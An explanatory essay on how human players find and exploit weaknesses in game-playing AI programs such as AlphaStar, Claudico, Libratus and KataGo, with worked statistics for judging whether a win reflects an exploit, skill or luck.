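Joona "Serral" Sotala of Finland knew he was playing AlphaStar when he lost to it 4–1 in early November 2019 at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention. In 2018 he had become the first player from outside South Korea to win the world championship, according to PC Gamer's *Serral becomes first non-Korean to win StarCraft 2's biggest prize*.

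The result comes second-hand from a TL.net thread in which franzji (2019) shared a video of a BlizzCon discussion and forum users linked to TLO's Twitter posts. One of these users said both sides played Zerg, while another thought Protoss was involved. If both were Zerg, the score fits AlphaStar's ladder record, in which its Zerg version won five of six games against Zerg players and did worse against the other two races.

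Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys, according to one of the posters. That is a serious handicap for someone who gives hundreds of commands a minute largely from habit. The match was also only five games long, and each of two evenly matched players would have about a 19% chance of winning 4–1 or 5–0. So the match is weak evidence that AlphaStar was the better player, and it gave Serral little chance to look for a weakness.

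### Weaknesses that people saw in the replays

DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* quotes MaNa as saying that the new limits made for good games, "even though, as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses". He doesn't list them there. In a statement for the paper, TLO said that now that AlphaStar had a camera, it did not always catch everything when he did several things at once. He had advised DeepMind and was a co-author of the paper, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate this.

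Korzekwa describes other mistakes from replays that players believed showed AlphaStar. It trapped its own units in its base with buildings, crowded its army into a narrow passage to reach a single enemy unit placed there as bait, and stuck with a plan that was not working. He compares these with the mistake that MaNa exploited in January, and suspects that this kind of training tends not to teach a program to avoid them.

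BronzeKnee, a poster in franzji's thread who had watched the replays, similarly complained that AlphaStar struggled when attacked in several places at once and repeatedly walked into the same trap. The poster placed it in the lower half of Grandmaster level and was certain of beating it with a risky early attack, but didn't claim to have played it.

These observations suggest attacking in two places, seeing which bait draws the army away, and repeating it. MaNa had won with a similar plan. But it might not have worked often against the final AlphaStar, which had trained for 44 days against exploiters. The exploiters started from the same network as the main agents, one that imitated human players, so they could at least have tried raids. An early attack seems less promising, because DeepMind also tested the main agents against programs trained to follow 17 strategies, including early attacks,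 and the main agents' results improved steadily as training went on.

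## Probing poker programs for leaks

AlphaStar's ladder opponents could study its mistakes in replays but could not play it again to test them. Poker professionals have played tens of thousands of hands against a single program, with nights between sessions to analyse them. Random cards made it hard for them to judge a plan, because a good one can lose for days and a bad one can win.

Most of these tests used heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Before each hand, one player must bet 50 chips (the small blind) and the other 100 (the big blind). Each player gets two private cards. The hand has four rounds of betting, and the dealer turns up three shared cards before the second round and one more before each of the last two. A player can fold and give up the pot, call the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand from the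 private and shared cards wins. In the research version, both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds.

A player who bets only with good cards reveals when their hand is strong, so a sound strategy includes bluffs in the right proportion. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player using an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The strongest programs for heads-up (two-player) poker try to approximate such a strategy. A leak is a systematic departure from the equilibrium strategy that an opponent can repeatedly exploit.

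Researchers usually give results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, the average of 500 in the small blind and 1,000 in the big blind. Strong professionals win about 50 mbb, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

### Why unusual bet sizes cause trouble

No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, largely because players can bet any amount. The leading programs of the mid-2010s therefore solved a much smaller version of the game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. If the opponent bet a different amount, the program treated it as a nearby allowed size and looked up its reply to that size.

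Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, describes how Claudico, a program he helped build at Carnegie Mellon University, did this. Let x be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let A and B be the nearest smaller and larger sizes in the small game. Claudico treated the bet as A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and otherwise as B. Suppose the opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, so x = 0.2, and the nearest sizes are 0 (no bet) and 0.25. The formula gives 0.05 / 0.3, or one sixth. One time in six, Claudico would carry on as though the opponent had not bet. Its figure for the size of the pot would then be wrong, and the error could grow with each later bet.

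### How to look for a leak

The prober picks a bet size that the program's small game probably lacks, uses it many times in similar situations, and records how often the program folds, calls and raises.

The prober then works out whether bluffing against the program is profitable. In a hypothetical example, the pot is 500 chips in the last round and the prober bets 300 with a worthless hand. The bet wins 500 if the program folds and loses 300 if it doesn't, so the bluff breaks even when the program folds 300/800, or 37.5%, of the time. If the program folds 45% of the time, each bluff earns an average of 0.45 × 500 − 0.55 × 300 = 60 chips, or 600 mbb. If the situation comes up once in 20 hands, the bluff adds 30 mbb per hand overall, more than half of a strong professional's usual win rate.

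The prober then tests the leak on new hands, because someone who checks fifty situations will find two or three that look unusual by luck alone. If the leak is still there, the prober makes the bet at every opportunity and looks for similar situations where the program makes the same mistake.

That last step would be risky against a person. Folding too often loses no money against an equilibrium player, so the prober can profit from it only by bluffing more than an equilibrium strategy would. An observant opponent could then call more often and win the money back. Claudico did not adjust to its opponents. Jason Les, who played against it, told Card Player that his team could therefore exploit a weakness repeatedly without worrying that the program would notice.

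### How luck hides a leak

After n hands, a player's average result has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the result of one hand. Published match results give estimates of σ. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, report that their program Libratus beat four professionals by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands, with a P value of 0.0002. That P value puts the result about 3.7 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was about 40 mbb and σ was about 14 big blinds. Ganzfried's figures for Claudico's match imply a σ between 13 and 16 big blinds.

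With a σ of 14, a win rate of 50 mbb takes about 310,000 hands to reach two standard errors above zero. The invented leak is worth 30 mbb, so it would take about 870,000 hands to detect from the winnings. Counting folds is much quicker, because the gap between 45% and 37.5% reaches two standard errors after about 180 bluffs, or roughly 3,500 hands. A prober should therefore judge a leak by the program's replies and largely ignore the day's score.

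Organisers can also reduce the effect of luck on the results. In a duplicate match, two people play the same deals with the cards reversed, so good cards for one are bad cards for the other. A newer method, AIVAT, corrects each result for the luck of the deal and of the program's random choices without biasing the average. Provost and colleagues say it cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a match needs only a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

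### Limit poker

Researchers started with limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, so players probing for leaks can't try unusual ones. Billings and colleagues (2003), in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-Scale Poker*, shrank the game by a factor of 100 billion and solved the smaller version. They reported that the resulting programs could beat strong players and compete with world-class ones.

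In 2007 the University of Alberta's program Polaris played professionals in four duplicate sessions of about 500 hands each. According to the university's *The First Man-Machine*, the professionals drew the first session, lost the second and won the last two, finishing $395 ahead. They may have been learning as they went, but the sessions were too short to tell, and they had lost $925 in the second session alone. The next year an improved Polaris beat three of six professionals, lost to two and tied with one.

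Lisý and Bowling (2016) write in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that a program called Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em in 2015. Cepheus probably had no leak large enough for a person to use.

### Claudico in 2015

Between 24 April and 8 May 2015, Les, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk each played 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against Claudico at a casino in Pittsburgh. Together they won 732,713 chips, or 92 mbb per hand. Ganzfried reports that the result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

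In a university press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, Spice and Watts (2015) called the result a statistical tie. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, agreed, and noted that the margin was less than half a percent of the $170 million in play money bet during the match, according to The Robot Report. But that percentage is a poor test, because a strong professional's usual win rate would be only about a quarter of a percent by the same measure. If the two sides had been equally good, luck would have produced a margin this large less than one time in ten, so the people were probably better.

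Li won 529,033 chips, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482. Over 20,000 hands, the standard error is about 100 mbb per hand, or 200,000 chips in total, so we can't tell from these scores who was best at finding leaks.

The players relied mainly on odd bet sizes. Les said they made "weird bet sizes all over the place" once they found ones that confused the program. In one hand Claudico had put nearly 10,000 chips into the pot, but it played as if it had put in about 7,000 because it had treated an earlier raise as smaller than it was. It folded an ace and a four of the same suit, which would have won about a third of the time against the opponent's pair of nines. At the true pot size, it needed to win only about a quarter of the time for a call to be worthwhile.

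In another hand, a player raised slightly less than the smallest size in Claudico's small game. Claudico had only about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, but it did, and it later folded a strong hand after putting in about three-quarters of its chips. Such mistakes are rare, but a player who knows about them can cause more of them by repeatedly choosing sizes that aren't in the small game. Polk considered this Claudico's biggest weakness.

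Other leaks are less certain. Claudico often "limped", meaning it just matched the big blind instead of raising or folding. Les thought it limped with too many bad hands and so revealed them, according to Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*. Ganzfried says the players' own analysis suggested that Claudico made money on the hands it limped. Both may be right, since a play can be profitable and still be more predictable than it should be.

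Claudico's developers removed its very large bets partway through the match because the program was bluffing with the wrong hands. But Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that the bets had been making a profit.

### Libratus and its nightly repairs

Les and Kim came back in January 2017 with Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay to play 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. Each night the university gave the four players the records of the day's hands, which they searched together for weaknesses to attack the next day.

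By the end of the sixth day, the players were within 50,000 chips of Libratus. According to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), they decided that night to reraise every hand, using a single size they believed Libratus handled badly. They did this the next day and lost heavily, though Les and Kim thought this was partly bad luck.

The close score after six days was weak evidence that the players had found a leak. They were losing an average of 14 mbb per hand, compared with 147 mbb over the whole match. If the pace was even, they had played about 36,000 hands, which gives a standard error of about 74 mbb. The six-day result was therefore 1.8 standard errors better than the full-match result, so luck could account for much of the difference.

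The players also had trouble counting Libratus's replies. Online professionals normally use software that displays statistics about their opponent, but the players did not have it in Pittsburgh. "Is it folding less? We were never sure," McAulay said. They would agree to keep playing until they could check the records that night, which he said cost them a lot of money.

Libratus left its opponents fewer openings than Claudico had. From the third betting round on, and sometimes earlier, it solved the rest of the hand during play using the opponent's exact bet, so it didn't have to treat that bet as a different size. In a small test version of poker, Brown and Sandholm found that this reduced exploitability from 1,465 mbb to 119. Libratus also varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, so its opponents had to keep adapting.

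In the first two rounds, the program still usually rounded unfamiliar bets to a nearby size. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, the professionals became more aggressive early in the hand as the match went on. Sandholm thought they were trying to avoid the later rounds, where the program was strongest.

The nightly repairs dealt with the rounding in the first betting round. A program ranked the bet sizes the professionals had used that day by how often they came up and how far each was from a size Libratus already had a strategy for. It picked three, and a supercomputer worked out a strategy for each overnight. If the calculation had settled enough by morning, the new strategy went into use. Large holes sometimes took more than one night to fix, according to *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (Aupperlee,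 2017).

Repeating one reraise all day was about the worst way to attack Libratus. Repetition is a quick way to collect evidence about a leak, but it also gave that bet size higher priority for repair. The players could have spread their bets over many sizes, though they would have learned less about each.

Brown and Sandholm's program only filled gaps in its own strategy, without trying to model the professionals or exploit their mistakes, so the repairs should work against any opponent.

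Kim told Aupperlee that the players were "literally one step behind Libratus every day", and that each hole they found had either never been a hole or was gone by the next session. The scores don't show how much the repairs mattered. Roughly halfway through, Libratus was 693,531 chips ahead after about 56,700 hands, according to Slashdot's *An AI Is Finally Trouncing The World's Best Poker Players*, which works out to 122 mbb per hand. It finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, so it won about 170 mbb per hand over the remaining hands. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 80, so luck could easily explain the improvement, and nobody played an unrepaired copy for comparison.

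Before the match, Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 28 thousandths. So the professionals might have lost to it even without the repairs.

### DeepStack and Pluribus

DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, also calculates its replies during the hand. It played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, according to EEJournal's *Two research teams taught their AIs to beat pros at poker*. Only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands each was supposed to play, and DeepStack beat all 11, according to NVIDIA's *AI System Beats Pros at Texas Hold'em*. Brown and Sandholm point out that these players did not specialise in heads-up no-limit hold'em.

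The match was also a weak test for leaks. A situation that comes up once in 20 hands occurs about 150 times in 3,000 hands, slightly fewer than the invented example requires. The 22 players who dropped out averaged only about 540 hands.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. According to Card Player, it dominated opponents including Linus Loeliger and Greg Merson, the 2012 world champion. The equilibrium guarantee does not extend to six players, because someone who plays an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average when the other players' choices combine to hurt them. Brown et al. (2019) add that nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium in such games. Such a program could therefore have leaks that do not exist in the two-player game, but a person would find them harder to isolate with five opponents at the table.

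### Local best response

People can only estimate a program's leaks from the hands they see. Lisý and Bowling measured leaks directly with a method they called local best response, in which a simple program could look up how likely its opponent was to take each action with each possible hand.

At the start of a hand, the method treats all the victim's possible pairs of cards as equally likely. After each action, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the victim would take that action with it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the victim has a strong hand 30% of the time, and bets 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

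The method then estimates the value of each possible bet or raise of size a as

f·P + (1 − f)·(w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·(c + a))

where P is the pot, c is the amount needed to call, f is the chance that the victim folds, and w is the chance of beating the hands that don't fold. With P = 500, c = 0, a = 300, f = 0.45 and w = 0, this gives the same 60-chip profit as the bluff in the earlier example. The method makes the bet with the highest value, calls if that is better, and folds if every option loses. It assumes that nobody will bet again, which is crude, but its average winnings still give a lower limit on the victim's exploitability.

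Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives their losses in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. For the last two columns, the method only checked or called in the first two betting rounds.

| Program | Method may only fold or call | Pot-sized and all-in bets too | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
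| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

Allowing for luck, every program's exploitability was above 3,180 mbb per hand, more than four times what it would lose by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, the winner of each match among the top three programs had won by less than 24 mbb per hand. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four programs but had lost to Slumbot, so match results were a poor guide to the size of a program's leaks.

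Most of the losses came from treating similar hands as identical. The programs' small games almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets, so the programs rarely had to round them, and the method still won thousands of mbb. The professionals had mostly used unusual bet sizes against the programs, and a player can notice the effects of those during a match. Players see a program's cards only at the end of some hands, so they would find it much harder to detect that it plays two different hands alike.

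Claudico was an improved version of the program that won the 2014 competition, and it was built in much the same way. Lisý and Bowling did not test it, but if it was as exploitable as the programs they did test, the professionals' 92 mbb was at most about 3% of what a perfect opponent could have won.

A fifth program distinguished every hand but had only a few bet sizes. Limited to those sizes, local best response lost 536 mbb per hand to it. A full calculation still found a leak of 90, so a program can beat this method and have leaks. With 56 sizes, the method won 2,403, and with just five (the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in) it won 1,849. A person could remember those five, but the method also used the exact probability that the program held each hand.

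### Playing today's solvers

Professionals now study with programs called solvers, which calculate near-equilibrium play for almost any situation. One of them, GTO Wizard AI, beat the poker program Slumbot by 0.194 big blinds per hand over 150,000 hands in 2022. It calculates its strategy during play and doesn't adjust to its opponent, so in principle a person could probe it for as long as they liked.

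Provost and colleagues, who work for the company behind it, say such matches are rare because top professionals expect to be paid about what they could earn at high stakes, and because the matches must run for weeks to even out luck. The company's March 2026 benchmark tested language models instead, over 5,000 hands each. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 160 mbb per hand after the AIVAT correction.

GPT-5.3 has at least one leak that a person could exploit. Before the shared cards appear, it reraises only with its very best hands, so an opponent who raises and is then reraised can safely fold most hands. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust its play to take advantage of such habits, so the 160 mbb does not include what an opponent could win by doing so.

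## Judging whether a win is an exploit, skill or luck

Poker researchers play tens of thousands of hands to tell a real edge from luck. News that a person has beaten a superhuman program at Go or Dota 2 usually rests on far fewer games, sometimes only one. A reader can still learn a lot by asking six questions in this order:

1. Which version of the program played, on what hardware, and with how much thinking time?
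2. Was it an even game, or did one side have a head start?
3. How many attempts lie behind the reported wins?
4. Can the same person do it again?
5. Can other people do it?
6. Does the method fail against ordinary strong players?

### Which program played, and under what settings

OpenAI Five lost to two human teams in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019. According to OpenAI, the April version won 99.9% of its games against the August one, a gap of about 1,200 Elo points. The true gap is probably smaller, because those games used the April version of Dota 2, which the older bots had not trained on. Even so, OpenAI Five was much harder to beat in April 2019 than in August 2018.

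The amount of search matters as much. In one test, the adversary that tricked KataGo into passing won all 160 games against it when it played without search. When KataGo searched with eight visits per move, it lost only 15% of the games, and with 32 or more the trick stopped working. KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits, so the passing trick never beat a superhuman program.

A weaker version is not always easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of its training, the same adversary won only about 22% of its games against a much older and weaker KataGo network, because it had adapted too closely to the newest one.

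A program's weakened settings may also not show in the score. In August 2018 OpenAI Five beat a strong human team 2–1. GosuGamers reports that after the bots had won the first two games, OpenAI let the audience choose the bots' heroes for the third, and the audience deliberately chose badly. Someone who sees only the score might conclude that the humans had about a one-in-three chance of winning a game.

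### Head starts

PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits Shin Jin-seo's two-stone handicap. The article also gives the match length as three hours, which is roughly how long the last game took.

A head start makes a win less impressive if the winner received it and more impressive if the opponent did. Shin's wins with a head start don't challenge KataGo's superiority in even games, while Pelrine's win after giving his opponent nine stones is stronger evidence than a win in an even game would be. Unequal thinking time, as in Shin's match, also acts as a head start, but its value is harder to express in points.

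### How many attempts lie behind a win

If people have a chance p of winning each game, the chance of at least one win in n games is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a program beats human teams in 99.9% of games. A team that plays once will almost certainly lose, but over the 4,117 games that people finished in the Dota Arena, there would be a 98% chance of at least one human win.

Irpan (2019) made this point before the Arena opened, under the heading "A Million 3k MMR Teams at Five Million Keyboards Have to Win Eventually". (An MMR, or matchmaking rating, of 3,000 was close to average.) He contrasted the Arena with AlphaGo Master, a later version of AlphaGo that won 60 games out of 60 against professionals. That record only shows, with 95% confidence, that the professionals' chance of winning each game was below about 6%. At 6%, people would have won about 250 of the games they finished in the Arena.

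Reports often omit the number of attempts, as they do for Pelrine's win against KataGo at 100,000 visits. One win in one attempt is compatible with any true win rate above 2.5%. If he needed several attempts, the rate could be lower.

The number of attempts can affect how to interpret a win. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the repaired KataGo at 512 visits, but only three at 4,096 visits with a different ring. If his chance had been 5% per game both times, he would have had a 14% chance of winning within three attempts. So his faster success is only weak evidence that the new ring worked better.

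Reports also mix up games, teams and players. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 42 teams beat the bots, but 29 teams won a total of 42 games. Berner and colleagues write at one point that the bots defeated 99.4% of human players, but that figure is the share of games the bots won.

### Worked example: 14 wins in 15

Pelrine's record against the KGS bot JBXKata005 is a good test of whether a person can repeat a win. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true win rates that fit the result. Its lower end is the rate p at which 14 or more wins in 15 would happen only 2.5% of the time:

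15·p^14·(1 − p) + p^15 = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.68. At the upper end, 14 or fewer wins would happen 2.5% of the time, so 1 − p^15 = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.998. Pelrine's true win rate was probably between 68% and 99.8%. A player with an even chance in each game would win at least 14 of 15 games about once in 2,000 tries.

The implied Elo gap is 400·log10(14/1), or about 460 points, with an interval from about 130 to 1,100. If JBXKata005 was as strong as the world's best human player, who was then rated 3845, Pelrine's implied rating would be about 4300. He is a strong amateur, so his general ability can't explain the gap.

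Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, which gives an interval of 30% to 93% for his win rate. He lost four games in total across the two programs. If the attack worked equally well on both, there would be a 13% chance that at least three of those losses came against Leela Zero, so the difference between the two records could easily be luck.

These calculations assume that the player's chance of winning stays the same from game to game, but a person who is still learning may be better at the end than the average suggests. They also assume that the player did not use the score to decide when to stop. Someone with a 30% chance per game who keeps playing until they are ahead will succeed 43% of the time (0.3/0.7). But stopping while ahead can't plausibly explain a 14–1 record, because the chance that such a player would ever be 13 wins ahead is (0.3/0.7)^13, or about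 one in 60,000.

### Worked example: ten wins in the Dota Arena

People won 42 of the 7,257 games in the Arena, or 0.58%. Excluding abandoned games, they won 42 of 4,117, or 1.02%, which probably overstates a typical team's chance of winning.

One team won ten games. The table shows how likely ten straight wins are for different chances of winning each game, first for one team and then for at least one team in a group where every team plays ten games.

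| Chance per game | One given team | At least one of 29 teams | At least one of 3,193 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10^20 | 3 in 10^19 | 3 in 10^17 |
| 30% | 1 in 169,000 | 1 in 5,800 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 2.8% | 96% |

The last column shows how selection can mislead. If all 3,193 teams in the Arena had been as good as the bots, some team would almost certainly have won ten games in a row, and the streak wouldn't show that this team was special. But people would then have won about half their games, and only 29 teams won any. The middle column is therefore closer to what happened, and there the streak is unlikely even with a 50% chance of winning each game. The team probably had a better than even chance in each game by the time it was winning.

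This depends on the wins being consecutive. ESTNN's *Open AI has a 99%+ Win-Rate Over Human Players* says they were, citing the Arena's leaderboard, but not every report says so. GamesBeat reports that the most active player spent nearly 30 hours against the bots, or about 40 games of 45 minutes. Ten wins in 40 games would give a win-rate interval of 13% to 41%, so even if the team lost 30 games, it was far better than the average Arena team.

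The numbers can't show whether everyone played fairly, and ONE Esports mentions allegations of cheating by human players.

### Worked example: two wins in three

Shin beat KataGo 2–1, which gives an exact interval of 9% to 99% for his chance of winning each game. A player with a 60% chance per game wins at least two games out of three 65% of the time, and a player with a 30% chance does so 22% of the time, as calculated earlier, so three games are hardly enough to distinguish the two.

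They do rule out the most pessimistic predictions. The Korea Times reported that some analysts had suggested a person might need a six-stone handicap. If they were right and Shin had, say, a 2% chance of winning each game at two stones, he would have won the series about once in 850 tries.

Shin Jin-seo's own estimate was higher. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70% if he could take it into the endgame. If half the games turned into fights and half reached the endgame, he would win about 37% of them, and a three-game series about 32% of the time.

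Point margins are more informative than wins and losses, but they don't help much in this match. Shin started each game about 18.5 points ahead and lost roughly 47, 14 and 7 points in the three games. The average loss is 23 points, with a standard error of about 12, so the true average could easily be above or below his head start. The 47 is also an estimate from the position in which he resigned, after he had taken risks to catch up.

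Shin's practice games would be better evidence, but the reports conflict. IBTimes Australia reports that he won none of them with two stones, while Shin told the Korea JoongAng Daily that he couldn't win a single game at first but "began winning more" as he prepared. The direct quotation seems more reliable, though neither report says how many games he played. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 games, which would take more than three months at one five-hour game a day.

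### Wins by other people, and software faults

A win is less likely to come from luck or unusual talent if other people can use the same method. Several people besides Pelrine have beaten engines with the cyclic attack, and online players found new ring shapes that fooled KataGo. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Wu added these shapes to KataGo's training, and the share of self-play games that started from such positions grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent.

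When others fail to repeat a win, the failure is harder to interpret. A weaker player may understand the plan and still lose too much in other parts of the game, and Dota players had only a few days to copy one another.

A win caused by a software fault can pass all of these checks. If a program crashes whenever its opponent makes a certain odd move, anybody can repeat the win, and the move would be useless against a person. The reader therefore has to look at how the game ended. Selene lost its shogi game to Nagase by a foul, and two of Levy's four wins over Cray Blitz came from hardware failures. None of these losses shows that the program judged a position badly.

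Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 250 games to judge whether wins by the passing trick were exploits, skill or luck. KataGo lost all 247 games in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. After its last move, it predicted a win by an average of 134 points, but it lost by 86. The losses therefore came from a bad decision by the network, not a crash.

### Trying the method on strong players

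Testing the method against people helps to separate an exploit from better play. The cyclic adversary scored 97.3% against KataGo, which would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo, but it earned only a novice rank against people on KGS.

The test is harder to apply to a person's win. Pelrine would beat most people whatever he played, so the test should be whether his method works on strong players, and nobody seems to have published games in which he tried the cyclic attack on them. However, in a typical game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. This suggests that a strong player would be unlikely to fall for the attack often.

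By this test, Shin's wins count mainly as skill, but the Dota team with ten wins is harder to classify. The team may have been good at split pushing, which human teams also use against each other, but it also relied on the bots' slow reactions to attacks on their main building. Nobody tested the same five players and plan against a professional team.

A strategy that fails against strong players is not necessarily an exploit, because ordinary bad moves fail against them too. In 1997, Kasparov played a quiet opening move against Deep Blue that was slightly worse than the usual ones, and it did not help him.

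## Telling exploits people can use from exploits that need a computer

Some genuine exploits are useless to a person playing without a computer. Computers find weaknesses by trying far more positions than a person could, and some of those weaknesses take just as much computing to use. Five tests help predict whether a person could use an exploit.

### The tests

A player has to keep an exploit in mind for hours, so it should fit into a few sentences. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, people understand the cyclic attack well enough to copy it and to tell novices how to defend against it. A list of positions that an engine misplays helps a player only if the positions have something recognisable in common.

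The plan should also work when played inexactly, because people lose points and play moves in the wrong order. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of games from the same research project, includes ten games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, so someone copying it could lose 50 points to mistakes and still win. The timing was forgiving too. In a typical win that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary took more than 100 moves to surround the ring, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189.

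The player must be able to reach the weakness from many positions. The cyclic adversary starts from an empty board and wins with either colour, but only on boards of at least 12 by 12. It doesn't build rings on smaller boards.

A plan is more useful to a player if it works on several programs, since this suggests that it exploits a mistake they share rather than a quirk of one network. The player can then practise against one program and play another.

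Finally, the plan has to be within human speed and memory. One clue is whether the attacker gains from calculating more. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the cyclic adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. Its network also had only about 2% as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as KataGo's. A person couldn't use local best response, the method that exposed weaknesses in poker programs, because it recalculates the probability of every possible hand after each action.

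### Pointless stones that confuse an engine

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for positions in which a strong Go engine makes a mistake that an amateur can see. They added one or two pointless stones to positions from 99 recorded games, some played by versions of AlphaGo and some by professionals. In one example, Black could kill a group of white stones by playing at E1. After the researchers added stones at B19 and P1, on the edge of the board, KataGo with 50 visits played E11 instead, to save four of its own stones.

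A stronger setting of KataGo, with 800 visits, provided the reference estimates of the winning chances. A stone counted as pointless if it lay in an area that already belonged to one side and placing it changed the reference estimate by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. The attack succeeded if the engine's estimate then differed from the reference estimate by at least 50 points, or if the engine chose a move that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 points according to the reference.

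Running the examiner on every candidate would have taken too long, so the researchers used a shortcut for the attack on the estimate. If the engine's new estimate is at least 50 points from the examiner's new one, and the examiner's has moved by at most 10, the engine's new estimate must be at least 40 points from the examiner's old one. Checking for this 40-point gap first ruled out more than 99% of the candidates.

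Without search, KataGo chose a losing move in at least one altered position from 92% of the games. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI did so in 96% to 97%. When KataGo searched with 25 visits, the method still found a losing move in all 19 of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. With 50 visits, it found one in 13 games (68%) and reversed KataGo's evaluation of who was winning in 11 (58%).

These rates overstate how often an engine goes wrong, because one bad position among roughly 600,000 candidates was enough for a game to count. KataGo was also not superhuman in these tests, since it used fewer than the 128 or so visits that Wang and colleagues estimate it needs to reach that level.

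To check that people could see the mistakes, Lan and colleagues showed 100 random examples to three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of the examples, and agreed about the rest after longer thought and discussion. They then judged the engines' bad moves, with each engine's original choice as a hint. They recognised every mistake by an engine without search, but only 70% of those by engines that searched, whose errors were subtler.

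### Why a person cannot use the added stones

Recognising such a mistake is much easier than causing it. In each altered position the engine is about to move, having passed or placed a pointless stone on its previous turn, and an opponent can't make it do either. Wang and colleagues object that anyone able to choose the engine's moves could make it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to guide an engine into these positions.

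A person also could not find the stones. Against KataGo without search, the method evaluated an average of about 128,000 positions per game to find a losing move. At one position per second, that would take a person about 36 hours.

The method also worked less well on lopsided games, which are the usual result when a person plays a superhuman engine. In 20 games where one side was a weaker KataGo network with only five visits, adding a single stone never produced a losing move.

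The finding that the engines relied too much on the most recent move may be more useful to players. In the E1 example, KataGo's network chose the right move even without search once its input showed an ordinary white move as the latest one. Averaging the network's proposals over two move orders reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

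Leela Zero made a similar mistake when it responded near a new stone instead of repairing its ladder. A person could try leaving a threat on the board and playing far away from it. This tactic can be explained in one sentence and needs no specially placed stones, but Lan and colleagues did not try it in a game.

### The passing trick and its scoring rule

The trick that made KataGo pass too early depended on how a computer counts the score. Wang and colleagues used a version of Tromp–Taylor, a rule set for computer Go. An empty point counts for a player only if the empty area around it touches no enemy stones, so one stray enemy stone can stop a large area from counting.

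Suppose each side has 50 stones on the board. The attacker has 45 of them around a corner that contains 30 empty points, and five scattered elsewhere. The other 231 empty points form one connected region that touches stones of both colours, so they count for neither side. The attacker has 50 + 30 = 80 points and KataGo has 50, before any bonus for moving second. Human players would agree to remove the five stray stones, and KataGo would then win 286–75.

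The researchers' version of the rules removes stray stones only from areas that a player would keep even after passing for the rest of the game. KataGo's areas were not yet that secure, and it passed when it could have secured them by playing on.

Lan and colleagues argue that the trick does not beat KataGo, because KataGo would win under realistic scoring. They are right about ordinary games between people. However, KataGo's input included the rules in force, and its developer estimated that between a few percent and 20% of its training games used nearly the same rules. KataGo did make a mistake, although an opponent could benefit from it only when a computer counted the score.

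A beginner could use this trick. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple program that played random legal moves as near the edge of the board as possible. Playing White, it won 45% of its games against KataGo without search, usually because of White's bonus points. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to this program and to one that chose its moves completely at random.

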